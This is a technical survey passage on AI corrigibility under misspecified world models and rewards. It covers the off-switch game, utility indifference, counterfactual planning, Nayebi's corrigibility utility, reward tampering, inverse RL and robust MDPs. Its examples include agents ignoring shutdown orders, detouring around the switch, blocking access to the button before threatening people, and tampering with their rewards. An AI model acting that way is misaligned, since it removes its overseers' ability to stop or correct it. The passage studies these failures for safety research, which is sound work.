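Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left the effects of a misspecified model to future work. Carey (2017) constructed a counterexample in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*. CIRL (cooperative inverse reinforcement learning) is the broader theory behind the off-switch game. In CIRL, a machine learns what a human wants by observing the human's choices.

In Carey's example, a human knows the value of a parameter θ, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and recommends actions to an AI system. A risky action has a reward of 2 − 52θ, which is either 2 or −50. A safe action has a reward of 1. The system doesn't know θ but can infer it from the recommendations. It has the correct reward formula with probability 0.9, but with probability 0.1 its programmers have made a sign error and it computes the risky action's reward as 2 + 52θ.

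The faulty system assigns the risky action a value of either 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so it takes the risky action whatever the human recommends. When θ is 1, the real result is −50. The system is faulty and θ is 1 with probability 5%, which contributes −2.5 to the expected value. In the remaining cases, the best the human can get is 2 when θ is 0 and 1 when θ is 1, which contributes 1.45 after weighting by probability. The expected value is therefore at most −1.05 under any human policy.

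Carey then lets the human order a shutdown, worth 0, after the system has started on the risky path. The faulty system ignores the order because it expects 2 or 54 from carrying on. The human's behavior does change its beliefs about θ, but it rates carrying on above shutting down for every value of θ. This doesn't contradict the off-switch theorem, which assumes that the true reward function is among those the agent considers (the realizability assumption, applied to rewards).

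The main error Carey considers is in the reward, but a wrong transition function can have the same effect when the reward is right. Suppose a robot correctly rates a flooded basement at −50, but its model assigns zero probability to a leak from the valve it is about to open. In the off-switch game, this robot has p = 1. If it assigns any probability to its operator stopping a harmless action by mistake, it expects less reward from waiting than from acting.

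Carey also describes an error in how the system represents its actions, which a test for bad models proposed in 2017 by Smitha Milli and colleagues would miss. In this test, the system does what the human suggests for a trial period, and starts making its own decisions only if its model predicted those suggestions accurately. Suppose the human always chooses the better of two actions, but the system represents the two as a single action, which it carries out by doing the worse one. Its predictions look perfect during the trial because it can't tell the actions apart, so it passes the test and then does the worse one indefinitely. If the better action was shutting down, the system never shuts down.

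Hard-coding the system to obey a shutdown order whatever it believes fixes the original example, but it can fail if the system is able to avoid receiving the order. In the original example, the human can recommend the safe action and order a shutdown if the system starts on the risky path. A correct system then gets 1 and a faulty one 0, so the expected value is 0.9. Carey also considers a version with a route around the state in which the human can give the order. The faulty system predicts that it would have to obey an order, so it takes the detour, and the expected value is negative again.

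### Compensating the agent for shutdown

If the agent avoids the button because it would lose reward by shutting down, designers could try rewarding it for shutting down. A large reward doesn't work in Carey's example, because the correct system shuts down too and produces nothing. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) discusses when it might nevertheless be a good idea to make being turned off an AI's primary goal. An agent with that goal has no reason to prevent its shutdown, but it has a reason to get someone to press the button, which the criteria of Soares and colleagues forbid. How it would do this depends on what its world model predicts will make people press the button.

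Utility indifference, which Stuart Armstrong proposed in 2010, is a more careful version. When the agent shuts down, it receives the reward it would have expected from continuing, so it should neither seek shutdown nor avoid it. Carey tests a simple implementation, in which this reward equals what the system expects once it has reached the button. If the detour around the button yields even slightly less reward than the direct path, the faulty system takes the direct path and shuts down when ordered, and the human can again get 0.9. If the detour yields slightly more, perhaps because the system can use the button's parts for something else, the system takes the detour and the expected value is negative.

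Utility indifference is very sensitive to errors in the world model because it deliberately makes the returns of two plans nearly equal. By the simulation lemma, a model with a return error of at most G is guaranteed to rank two plans correctly only if their predicted returns differ by more than 2G. However accurate the model is, the detour's advantage can be small enough to fall within that error.

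Carey considers a second implementation that gives the system the same reward on every route. The system is then exactly indifferent, so nothing determines what it does. Designers could add a rule that the system defers to the human when indifferent, but it would be indifferent whenever its choice affected the chance of shutdown, so it would defer on almost everything. Carey also shows that the simple implementation gives the system no reason to preserve the shutdown mechanism in any subagents it creates.

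Carey recommends a small shutdown module, simple enough for engineers to verify, that can override the rest of the system. The system should have no incentive to remove or ignore this module and a slight incentive to keep it, even if the system's rewards, prior beliefs or available actions are misspecified.

### Planning without the stop button

Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, removes the incentive to resist by changing the world model. AGI (artificial general intelligence) refers to hypothetical systems that match or exceed humans at general problem solving. Holtman distinguishes the "learning world", where the agent acts and collects data, from the "planning world", a model inside the agent that it uses to choose actions. The planning world normally imitates the learning world as closely as possible, but in a counterfactual planner it is designed to differ.

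Holtman's stop button works through a mode variable, which is either "go" or "stop". In "go" mode the agent carries out the action its planner recommends, and in "stop" mode it does nothing. Pressing the button permanently switches the mode to "stop". The planner uses ordinary value iteration with a learned transition function, and its calculation does not depend on the mode. The planning world may contain a button and people who press it, but the simulated agent carries on as before after they press it.

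Suppose a robot earns 1 per step for 100 steps, and its operator will press the button after step 10 unless the robot spends the first step covering it. An ordinary planner with an accurate model calculates a total of 10 if it ignores the button and 99 if it covers it, so it covers the button. Holtman's planner calculates 100 for ignoring the button and 99 for covering it, so it leaves the button alone. Changing the model's estimate of the probability of a press doesn't change this choice, because a press doesn't affect the simulated agent's ability to act.

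Holtman formally defines a planner as indifferent to a variable in its planning world if replacing that variable with any value would leave the expected reward unchanged. In a cause-and-effect diagram of the planning world, a planner is indifferent to any variable that has no path of arrows leading to a reward. This depends on which arrows exist, not on the numbers the agent learns for them. The planner therefore has no direct incentive to resist the button, whatever model it learns, which is a much stronger result about model error than anything in the off-switch game.

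The drawback is that the planning world is wrong about what happens after someone presses the shutdown button. A kitchen robot of this kind might start a step that is dangerous to leave half-finished, because no plan it considers includes an interruption. Holtman suggests that a more advanced design could run a prepared shutdown routine instead of doing nothing.

Holtman uses the same mode variable for two automatic interlocks. The first stops the agent after a fixed time. The second stops it if its expected reward in the planning world rises above a threshold, which is meant to catch a sudden jump in the agent's power. The second interlock relies on the learned model, so if the model underestimates what the agent can achieve, the expected reward stays low and the interlock won't stop the agent.

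The approach also works for corrections to the agent's goal. Holtman describes an agent with an input terminal where people can enter improved reward functions. Suppose the agent can either make 10 paperclips or use the terminal to give itself a reward function that returns 10^10000 at the next step. A planner that scores each future step with whatever function is in the terminal at that step will choose the terminal. Holtman's planner scores the whole future with the current function, so it gains nothing by tampering and makes the paperclips.

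*Corrigibility Transformation* is a 2025 recipe for making goals corrigible. As *Defining Corrigible and Useful Goals* explains, designers first give the agent the ability to reject any update without penalty, so that a "Shutdown" button becomes a "Please Shut Down" button. The expected reward of an action if the agent rejects all updates is then well defined, and the recipe uses these values to construct the new goal. *Corrigibility Transformation* describes this step as eliciting predictions, but an agent that always accepts updates gets no direct evidence about what would happen if it rejected them.

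### How the operators can still lose the switch

Holtman's result rules out a direct incentive to interfere with the stop button, but the agent can have other reasons to do so. For example, a paperclip maximizer might plan to threaten people into helping it make paperclips. If its model predicts human psychology well, it may find that threats are more effective when people can't reach the button, so it would block access first. A better world model makes this problem worse. Holtman notes that the incentive disappears if, in the planning world, the overseers always reach the button in time. The incentive can therefore remain if the model wrongly predicts that they will be too slow.

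The people in the planning world may also behave differently from real people because their situation is different. In Holtman's earlier simulations, the simulated people end up physically attacking the agent because their input terminal doesn't work. Holtman reports that this affects the agent's real behavior in complex and counterintuitive ways.

The physical equipment is another weak point. The agent with an input terminal is indifferent to the signal that the terminal sends, but it could still turn the terminal's metal into paperclips. Holtman proposes putting the terminal far from the paperclip factory and keeping scrap metal and spare parts closer to the factory. This works only if the agent learns that the nearby supply exists and takes less effort to use. Unlike the guarantee about the signal, the guarantee about the hardware therefore depends on the accuracy of the world model.

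Finally, the agent can destroy the switch by accident. Holtman discusses how an error in the model can make the best-looking action one that damages an interlock as a side effect, and how random exploratory actions can also damage it. Holtman accepts that no technique can provably reduce these risks to zero and recommends several independent safety mechanisms. The general bound from the theory of model error still applies to these accidents. With a one-step error of 0.0001, the chance of damaging the switch within 1,000 steps could be up to 9.5 percentage points higher than the model predicts.

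Indifference can make accidents more likely, because an agent that doesn't care whether its shutdown button works has no reason to be careful with it. If a robot's shortest route crosses the button's cable, Holtman's planner will take that route even when its model correctly predicts that this will cut the cable, unless the damage affects its reward in some other way. Carey asked for a slight incentive to keep the shutdown module, and leaving the button out of the plan doesn't provide one.

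### Rewarding the agent for waiting

Nayebi's design does include such an incentive. Its utility combines five scores, for deference, switch access, truthfulness, low impact and ordinary usefulness, with weights α₁ > α₂ > α₃ > α₄ > α₅. The deference score is +1 if the assistant waits for approval and −1 if it acts without approval or shuts itself down. This score depends only on the assistant's choice, not on any prediction about the results.

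In the one-round game this makes deference very robust. Nayebi proves it by taking any policy that sometimes fails to wait and replacing each failure with waiting. If usefulness lies between −B and B, the change raises utility by at least

Δ₁ = 2α₁ − 2α₃ − α₄ − 2Bα₅

for each unit of probability moved. The argument assumes the worst about truthfulness, impact and usefulness, but it gives waiting a perfect score for switch access. So if the assistant believes that waiting leaves the switch as it was, it waits whatever else it believes about the environment or the human. An assistant whose transition function is badly wrong in other respects still waits, and so does one that thinks its operator errs 6% of the time.

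A perfect score for switch access does not guarantee that the off switch works. The score is the negative of the change in the probability the assistant assigns to the switch working. Suppose a human approves a request to move a cabinet, and the move cuts the cable to the switch. If the assistant assigns a probability of 0.99 both before and after the move, it gets a perfect score. It will keep asking for approval in every round, but nothing will happen when the human answers "off". Nayebi justifies the perfect score in the proof by arguing that waiting never disables the switch, but an approved action that follows the wait can disable it.

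The approximate theorem doesn't clearly account for this either. If a planner picks a worse policy because its transition function is wrong, the shortfall from the best achievable utility counts as control error. But Nayebi defines the true utility using the assistant's own beliefs about the switch, so an assistant that is wrong about the switch can maximize its utility with no control error while the switch is broken. If the true utility were defined using the beliefs of a perfect observer, the mistake would count as model error.

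Nayebi changed the switch-access score in the version published in February 2026. The score now compares the predicted state of the switch with the state it would have been in if the assistant had done nothing that round, so the assistant no longer loses points for changes it didn't cause. Nayebi argues that an agent that proposes a flawed sensor would lose points, because the environment and not the agent's policy determines this do-nothing baseline, and suggests that separate monitors could estimate the baseline in practice. But the predicted state still comes from the assistant's beliefs. If the assistant doesn't know that its action will break the switch, the predicted state can match the baseline.

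### Corrigibility over many rounds

Nayebi's third theorem extends the result to agents that act repeatedly and create subagents. It adds a condition that ties the weights to the discount factor γ. There are three safety margins: Δ₁ for waiting, Δ₂ for telling the truth and Δ₃ for avoiding unnecessary impact. Each has to exceed

2 · B_max · γ/(1−γ), where B_max = α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅

B_max is an upper limit on the size of one round's total score, so the whole expression is the most the agent could gain in all later rounds by misbehaving now.

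Because the weights are in descending order, only very small discount factors can satisfy this condition. The impact margin Δ₃ is at most α₄, and α₁, α₂ and α₃ are each larger than α₄, so B_max is more than 4α₄. The condition therefore requires α₄ > 8α₄ · γ/(1−γ), so γ must be below 1/9. The margin for waiting also requires α₁ to be nearly twice α₄ or more, and all three margins together lower the limit on γ to 1/11. The effective horizon is then at most 1.1 steps. With weights of 5, 3, 2, 1 and 0.1, and B = 1, γ must be below 0.035.

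The appendix to the first version gives a less strict limit of 1/3 on the discount factor, on the grounds that designers can increase α₄ until the impact margin is large enough. But they then have to increase the three larger weights too, which raises B_max. For higher discount factors, the appendix proposes clipping the rewards. If clipping keeps every round's score between −c and c, misbehaving in one round can lower the agent's score by at most 2c. The condition requires this drop to exceed 2cγ/(1−γ), which is impossible once γ reaches 1/2. Nayebi revised the paper in November 2025, and the version published in February 2026 has the same condition.

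A tighter proof might relax the condition, but it can't simply drop it. Nayebi's deference score is 0 in any round where the assistant doesn't wait, act or shut itself down, which seems to include every round after a shutdown. Suppose γ is 0.9, and the agent predicts that its operator will say "off" if asked now but would not say so in any later round. If we count only the deference score, in units of α₁, waiting scores 1 now and nothing afterwards. Bypassing the operator once and then waiting in every later round scores −1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which approaches 8 over a long run. The agent bypasses the operator to collect future rewards for deferring. By this measure, bypassing scores higher whenever γ is above 2/3 and the run is long enough, so at ordinary discount factors deference again depends on the agent's predictions about people. Giving the agent the deference score after a shutdown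 as well would remove this incentive, which amounts to a form of utility indifference.

The theorem's bound on the probability of failure also grows quickly with the number of rounds, T. It multiplies the combined planning and utility errors by

1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + … + 1/γ^(T−1)

With γ below 1/11, this factor exceeds 2.5 billion for ten rounds. For the theorem to guarantee a failure probability below 1, the combined error would have to be less than one 2.5-billionth of the smallest amount by which a margin exceeds its threshold. The factor is this large because of discounting. Misbehaving in round 10 reduces the agent's return by less than a two-billionth as much as misbehaving in round 1, so a planner whose total return is almost perfect could still misbehave in the last round every time. A planner that met the same error tolerance anew in each round could avoid much of this growth, but the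 theorem doesn't assume such a planner.

Nayebi also models the gradual loss of oversight with a "control meter" that runs from 0 to 1. If the agent commits none of the failures above, the chance that the meter ever exceeds a level λ over T rounds is at most exp(−λ²/(2T)). Over ten rounds, this bound is at least 95% for every level on the meter, so it rules out very little.

These theorems assume that the agent keeps its five scores, and Nayebi considers separately what happens if an attacker changes them. No program can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility, because such a program would solve the halting problem (deciding whether an arbitrary program ever stops). Over a limited number of steps, a verifier can run the agent repeatedly in simulation and count the violations. Nayebi defines an agent as safe if its probability of a violation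 is zero, but the test in the first version's appendix passes any agent whose estimated rate is below 1/4, so an agent that violates corrigibility in one run out of ten could pass. The verifier also needs the environment written as a program. If the off switch works in that program but fails in reality, the simulated runs won't reveal the fault.

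## Theorems on reward when the dynamics differ

Designers usually test a reward function in one environment, such as a simulator, and then use it in another. The exploitation theorem compared two transition functions under a fixed reward. The theorems here compare two rewards, the one the designers intend and the one the agent optimizes. Even if both rewards rank all policies alike under the transition function used in testing, they may rank them differently under another. If the rewards differ only by a certain kind of bonus, they agree under every transition function. If the agent inferred its reward from human behavior, agreement is generally not guaranteed after even a small change in the transition function.

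### Bonuses that never change the ranking

An agent that earns reward only at the end of a task learns slowly, so designers often add bonuses for progress, but these can backfire. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes a 1998 experiment in which Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding a bicycle toward a goal but did not penalize it for riding away. The agent rode in circles around the starting point.

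Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that one form of bonus is always harmless. The designer assigns each state s a potential Φ(s), and moving from s to s′ then earns an extra

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The discounted bonuses over a whole run add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

If the potentials are bounded, all the shaping terms in the return cancel except −Φ(s₀). *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) states that every policy's expected return therefore falls by the same amount, the average potential of the starting state. The full ranking of policies stays the same. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that single steps around a loop can still earn positive bonuses, but the agent can't raise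 its total by going around it.

The terms cancel along every possible path, so the probabilities of the paths don't matter. This is useful because, as Klassen notes, a good potential approximates the optimal value of each state, and designers need some world model to estimate that. If the model is badly wrong, the bonuses may not speed up learning, but they still won't change the ranking. This guarantee has no δ and no limit on the horizon, but it covers only the bonuses, so the underlying reward still has to be right. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Any other kind of change to the reward, except multiplying it by a positive constant, can make a worse policy look best unless the designer assumes more about the environment.

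The cancellation does depend on the discount factor. Suppose a delivery robot is at a customer's door, where the potential is 10. Handing over the parcel is worth 5 and ends the task, at potential 0. If the designer calculates the bonuses with γ = 0.99, handing over the parcel earns 5 − 10 = −5, and each step of waiting earns 9.9 − 10 = −0.1. A planner that also uses 0.99 values waiting forever at −10, so it hands over the parcel, but one that uses 0.9 values waiting forever at −1, so it never does. Jiang and colleagues found that lowering the planning discount factor can help when the model is inaccurate, but a designer who does this also has to recalculate the bonuses with the new factor.

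### Rewards inferred from behavior

In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), a learner infers a reward function from demonstrations by a person or another agent. The learner needs a behavioral model, which describes how the demonstrator's actions depend on the reward. In the simplest model, the demonstrator always acts optimally. In another common model, Boltzmann rationality, an action's probability grows exponentially with its value, at a rate set by a "temperature" parameter. Under all the usual models, many different rewards explain the same behavior.

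Skalse and Abate (2023) showed in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that two rewards rank all policies in the same order if and only if one can be turned into the other by a combination of potential shaping (adding bonuses of the form above), multiplying by a positive constant, and S′-redistribution. Redistribution changes the rewards for an action's possible outcomes but keeps the action's expected reward the same. Since that expectation depends on the transition function, a redistribution that makes no difference under one transition function can make a large difference under another.

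Suppose an expert can send a cart down a ramp, which is worth 0, or carry the load down the stairs, which is worth 1. The expert always takes the stairs. On the ramp, the cart is equally likely to drift left or right. A learner could infer that drifting left earns K and drifting right earns −K. These rewards average to 0, so they explain the expert's behavior perfectly for any K.

Now someone resurfaces the ramp, and the cart drifts left 51% of the time. Under the inferred reward, the ramp is worth 0.51K − 0.49K = 0.02K. If K is 100, the ramp is worth 2, so the agent takes it. If K is 10,000, the ramp seems 200 times as valuable as the stairs. The transition function has changed by only 0.01 in total variation distance, but the demonstrations don't limit K.

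Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that this problem is general. Their theorems apply to any behavioral model that predicts the same behavior for rewards that differ only by redistribution, which includes all the common models. If the transition function changes in even a single state, some rewards that explain the same demonstrations have different optimal policies in the new environment. Skalse and Abate also measure how far apart such rewards can be, on a scale from 0 (the same ranking of policies) to 1 (opposite rewards). Whatever behavior the learner observes, and however small the change in the transition function, the rewards that explain that behavior include pairs whose distance in the new environment is arbitrarily close to 1.

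A large change in the dynamics can make a learned reward function fail even when the rewards are small. Skalse and Abate describe a slippery grid in which an agent that tries to move right goes right, up-right or down-right with equal probability. One reward function might give 1 for each of these moves, and another might give −1 for going straight and 2 for each diagonal. Both average 1, so it's impossible to tell them apart from demonstrations on the slippery grid. When the grid stops being slippery, the second reward function gives the agent −1 for every move to the right.

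These results describe what the demonstrations do not rule out, not what a learner will infer in practice. A learner that prefers simple rewards would probably set K to 0 for the ramp. Skalse and Abate explain that such a preference gives a guarantee only if the true reward is also likely to be simple and the behavioral model is robust to the error in question among simple rewards.

A wrong world model can also distort the reward that a learner infers from demonstrations. Suppose the true reward is 100 for drifting left and −100 for drifting right, and the cart drifts left 51% of the time during the demonstrations. The ramp is worth 2 on average, so the expert takes it. A learner that believes the odds are even would calculate an average of 0 from those rewards, so it has to explain the expert's choice some other way, perhaps with a flat reward of 2 for using the ramp. If the chance of drifting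 left later falls to 49%, the ramp is worth −2 on average, but the learner keeps using it.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, prove that a learner with a slightly wrong transition function has no guarantee of keeping its error below 0.5 on their scale. An error of 0.5, which they describe as very large, corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees between the true and inferred rewards. The same is true if the learner is slightly wrong about the demonstrator's discount factor. This is a serious problem for learning from people because published estimates of human discount rates vary widely. A wrong temperature is harmless because it only multiplies the inferred reward by a constant.

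### What limits the damage

The most direct remedy is to limit K. If the difference between the true reward and the inferred one varies by at most B across an action's outcomes, changing the transition function by δ changes the gap between their expected values by at most δB. In the ramp example B is 2K, so with K at 1 and δ at 0.01 the distortion is at most 0.02, too small to make the ramp look better than the stairs. But the limit must also be wide enough to include the true reward. If the worst accident is 100,000 times as bad as an ordinary delivery is good, a limit that includes the accident allows a distortion worth up to 1,000 deliveries per step at the same δ.

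Another option is to consider only rewards that depend on the state and action, not on the outcome. The learner then can't reward drifting left with K, and Skalse and Abate note that their transfer theorem no longer applies. This helps only if the true reward has that form. A reward for attempting a jump, for example, stays the same when the jump becomes more dangerous. The learner can also still add K to the reward for whatever the cart does next if it ends up on the left, and subtract K if it ends up on the right. This doesn't affect the expert's choices at either spot, and it cancels out at the top of the ramp when the odds are even. At 51%, the distortion of 0.02K returns, reduced only by one step of discounting. Skalse and Abate mention this kind of ambiguity, which is potential shaping averaged over the training dynamics. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement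 Learning* (2024) considers rewards that depend only on the state, and derives a matrix-rank condition that the training dynamics must satisfy for the learned reward to transfer.

Demonstrations in a second environment can settle the question. If the ramp were tilted so that the cart drifts left 80% of the time, the ramp would be worth 0.6K, so an expert who still takes the stairs can't have a K above about 1.7. Tilting it the other way rules out large negative values. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that a learner can recover a reward that transfers to any transition function, given two experts who share a reward but face sufficiently different transition functions. It also gives a condition under which one expert is enough for small changes to the transition function. These results need not contradict Skalse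 and Abate, whose theorems allow rewards of any size that depend on the outcome in any way.

In many applications, changing the environment takes less effort than collecting more demonstrations. For example, a robotics lab can easily change an object's weight or friction, but each demonstration requires a skilled operator. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore let the learner choose the environment for each demonstration. It first cycles through all the available environments, then repeatedly picks the one where a demonstration would be most informative about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. After n rounds, the worst loss across the available environments is roughly proportional to 1/n, regardless of how many there are. For other environments, there can be an additional error that no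 amount of data removes. In experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the baselines.

Villin and colleagues assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, that the weights are bounded, and that the expert is optimal apart from a known amount of randomness. If the expert falls short of this, the guarantee gains an error proportional to the shortfall. They also assume that the learner knows the transition function of every training environment. Even a perfectly inferred reward ensures the right behavior in a new environment only if the agent plans with the correct transition function for it. If the agent's model of the new environment is wrong, the bounds on planning error still apply.

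### Rewards for states that never occur

Planners with flawed models also have to evaluate states that can't occur in reality. *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (Talvitie, 2018) illustrates this with Shooter, a simple video game in which a ship fires at targets. The reward is −1 for each shot, 10 for a hit and 20 for a bullseye. The explosion's shape depends on where the bullet hit. The model predicts each pixel of the next image from a small patch of the current one. For some pixels the patch is too small to include the bullet, so the model predicts a garbled explosion that the real game never displays.

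The rules of the game don't determine what reward this image should get. A reward function that checks for a proper explosion gives it no reward, so firing has no predicted benefit. Another reward function could give it 1,000 and still be correct in every state the game can reach. So the agent can still plan badly even if designers prove that its reward equals the intended one in every reachable state.

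Talvitie's solution is to fit the reward function to the model's mistakes. The learner runs the same actions in the model and in the real environment, and trains the reward function to assign each imagined state the reward that the agent actually received at that step. Let sₜ be the real state at step t, zₜ the imagined one, R the true reward and R̂ the learned one. Talvitie proves that the average error in the predicted return over T steps is at most

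Σ γᵗ⁻¹ · E|R(sₜ, aₜ) − R̂(zₜ, aₜ)|, summed from t = 1 to T

This bound has no term for the accuracy of the imagined states. If the learned reward function assigns the garbled bullseye a reward of 20, the garbling does no harm. The proof assumes that the real environment is deterministic and that actions in the simulated runs are chosen without looking at the state (choosing at random satisfies this).

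With the undersized patches, the agent planned poorly with the correct reward function, even after Talvitie had trained the model to correct its own errors during long predictions. When the reward function was also trained on imagined states, the agent did about as well as one planning with a perfect model. But a reward function trained this way is specific to one flawed model, so it may be wrong again after the model is updated. This training is also a poor way to learn about disasters, because the agent can only learn that an imagined crash deserves a large penalty by carrying out the same actions in reality and crashing.

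### Treating the written reward as evidence

Before deployment, designers may have only the reward function they wrote and tested in training. In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the agent treat this function as evidence about what the designers want. According to *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), the method assumes that designers are more likely to choose a reward function if it leads to behavior in the training environment that scores well by the true reward. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each candidate:

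P(true reward | written reward) ∝ P(written reward | true reward) · P(true reward)

*Inverse Reward Design* tests this in Lavaland, a grid of grass, dirt, targets and lava. The designer wants the robot to reach a target quickly, stay off the grass and avoid lava, but writes the reward for a training map that has no lava. Since any value for lava would have led to the same behavior on that map, the written reward provides no evidence about lava's true value. When the robot encounters lava on a new map, it is unsure how bad lava is, and a risk-averse planner goes around it. The method still worked when the robot had no feature for lava and had to reason from raw observations. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes several ways to plan cautiously, such as choosing the plan with the best worst-case reward over a sample of candidate reward functions.

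The same approach would work for the ramp. Suppose the agent considers K = −100, 0 and 100 equally likely. With the cart drifting left 51% of the time, the ramp is worth −2, 0 or 2, while the stairs are worth 1 in every case. The agent takes the stairs whether it plans for the worst case or maximizes the average. The candidates for K still have to be bounded, because otherwise any action whose odds have changed has an infinitely bad worst case, and the agent will avoid all such actions, even harmless ones.

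This caution covers uncertainty about the reward, not errors in the world model. The agent needs a correct model of the training environment to work out what behavior the written reward produced there, and a correct model of the new environment to predict where its plans lead. If its model has dirt where there is lava, the agent will rate the path as safe under every candidate reward. The true reward must also be among the candidates, an assumption that fails in Carey's example of a system with a faulty reward function.

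### Reward tampering and causal links

So far the agent has taken its reward function as given, but a capable agent might be able to change it. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two kinds of tampering. An agent can tamper with the reward function itself, for example by rewriting the program that computes its score, or with the function's inputs, for example by holding a picture in front of its camera.

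The proofs use causal influence diagrams, which show the agent's decisions, its rewards and other relevant variables, with arrows from each variable to the ones it can affect. The agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event would increase its reward. So it can have an instrumental goal to change a variable X only if a path of arrows leads from one of its decisions to X and then to a reward.

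One way to remove the path is to score future states with the current reward function, as Holtman's planner does. Today's action then cannot change the function that determines tomorrow's reward, because that function was fixed before the agent acted.

As with Holtman's stop button, a proof of this kind needs the right causal links but not the right probabilities. If the causal path that allows tampering is still there, however, the probabilities do matter. Suppose an attempt to tamper earns a reward of 10 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, while the intended task earns 1. An agent that maximizes expected reward tampers if it thinks the chance of success is above 10%, so a small error in its model can determine whether it tampers. Everitt and colleagues stress that a diagram can prove that an instrumental goal is absent but never that one is present, because an arrow means only that one variable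 may depend on another.

But leaving out an arrow is a strong claim about probabilities, because it means that one variable has no direct effect at all on another. If the real effect is tiny but not zero, the arrow belongs in the diagram and the proof no longer applies. A tiny effect can create an incentive, for the same reason that a 1% change in the odds was enough on the ramp. If tampering succeeds once in a million attempts, it is still worth trying when its reward is more than a million times the reward for the task.

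Some missing arrows are much easier to check than others. Engineers can confirm from the code that a planner scores its plans with the current reward function, but it is much harder to confirm that a robot's arm can't affect the camera that supplies its reward function, and a new gripper or a clever plan might make that assumption false. Everitt and colleagues describe their designs as robust to any increase in the agent's capability. If a proof relies on a physical barrier, this is true only as long as the more capable agent can't get past it.

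Everitt and colleagues' diagrams describe the real environment, so changing something counts as an instrumental goal only if it would actually increase the reward. But a planner acts on its own world model. If that model wrongly predicts that unplugging a sensor will increase the agent's reward, the agent will unplug it, even if a correct diagram has no path from the sensor to the reward. To prevent this, designers have to make sure that the path is also missing from the agent's model.

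## Constraints proved for a whole set of models

A proof that relies on the absence of a causal link holds whatever the transition probabilities are. It can't show that a robot falls on fewer than 5% of its walks, because that depends on the probabilities. Designers can instead prove the requirement for every transition function in an uncertainty set, and make the set wide enough to include the real one. If the falling robot's chance of a fall is between 0.0005 and 0.002 per step, its risk over 50 steps is at most 9.5%. The designers can therefore prove that the risk is below 10% without knowing the exact chance per step.

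### A game against the transition function

An MDP with an uncertainty set is a robust MDP. The agent chooses a policy, and an adversary who knows the policy picks the transition function in the set that gives that policy the lowest expected return. This return is the policy's robust value. Optimal policies can be very sensitive to errors in the transition probabilities, which led Iyengar (*Robust dynamic programming*, 2002) and Nilim and El Ghaoui (*Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, 2005) to develop the theory.

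Planning in a robust MDP is value iteration with one change:

V(s) ← max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ · min over P in U(s, a) of Σ P(s′) V(s′) ]

U(s, a) is the set of next-state distributions the adversary can choose from when the agent takes action a in state s. Suppose the model predicts a next state worth 10 with probability 0.7, one worth 6 with probability 0.2 and one worth 0 with probability 0.1, for an average of 8.2. If U(s, a) contains every distribution within total variation distance 0.1 of this prediction, the adversary moves 0.1 of the probability from the best outcome to the worst, and the average drops to 7.2.

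Finding the worst distribution often takes little more than sorting the next states by value. Iyengar found that the extra work typically grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. In *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (2003), Nilim and El Ghaoui reported that robustness came "at practically no extra computing cost" for the sets they used.

*Online Robust Planning under Model Uncertainty* (Shazman, Lev-Yehudi and colleagues, 2025) notes that the robust value is a lower bound on the policy's real return if the real transition function is in the set. In that case, the plan a robust planner chooses won't do worse on average than predicted, though the planner may reject a plan that would have done better.

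### Rectangularity

The robust equation lets the adversary choose separately for every state and action. This is the rectangularity assumption, which Iyengar describes as a form of independence in which the adversary's current choice does not limit its later ones. A weaker version, s-rectangularity, allows the adversary's choices for different actions in the same state to be linked but keeps its choices in different states independent.

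Without an assumption such as rectangularity, the worst choice at one state can depend on the choices at all the others, and updating one state at a time no longer works. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) cites a proof that the general problem is strongly NP-hard, so an efficient method for all cases is unlikely to exist. Grand-Clément (2026) writes in *Robust Markov Decision Processes: An Introduction Using Convex Optimization and Game Theory* that rectangularity is in a sense the weakest assumption under which updating one state at a time works.

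The rectangularity assumption can greatly overstate the risk. Suppose a robot has to pass through ten corridors, one of which is wet, and nobody knows which. The chance of a fall is 0.02 in the wet corridor and 0.001 in each of the others, so the route's true risk is 2.9%. A rectangular set has to allow 0.02 in every corridor, which lets the adversary make all ten wet at once and raises the worst-case risk to 18.3%. A designer with a 5% limit would then reject a route that meets it.

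Researchers have studied sets that rule out such coincidences. Grand-Clément covers a family called "lightning does not strike twice", which limits how many states can deviate from the model. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) examines sets that link the probabilities of some states but not others.

Independence does have one advantage for safety, because the proof can also cover an environment that changes over time. The robot whose motor heats up as it walks doesn't have a constant chance of falling. But if the adversary can choose any chance from 0 to 0.01 separately at each step, its options include the robot's real behavior. The bound on the risk of a fall over 50 steps is then 39.5%, compared with a true risk of 9.6%.

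### From samples to an uncertainty set

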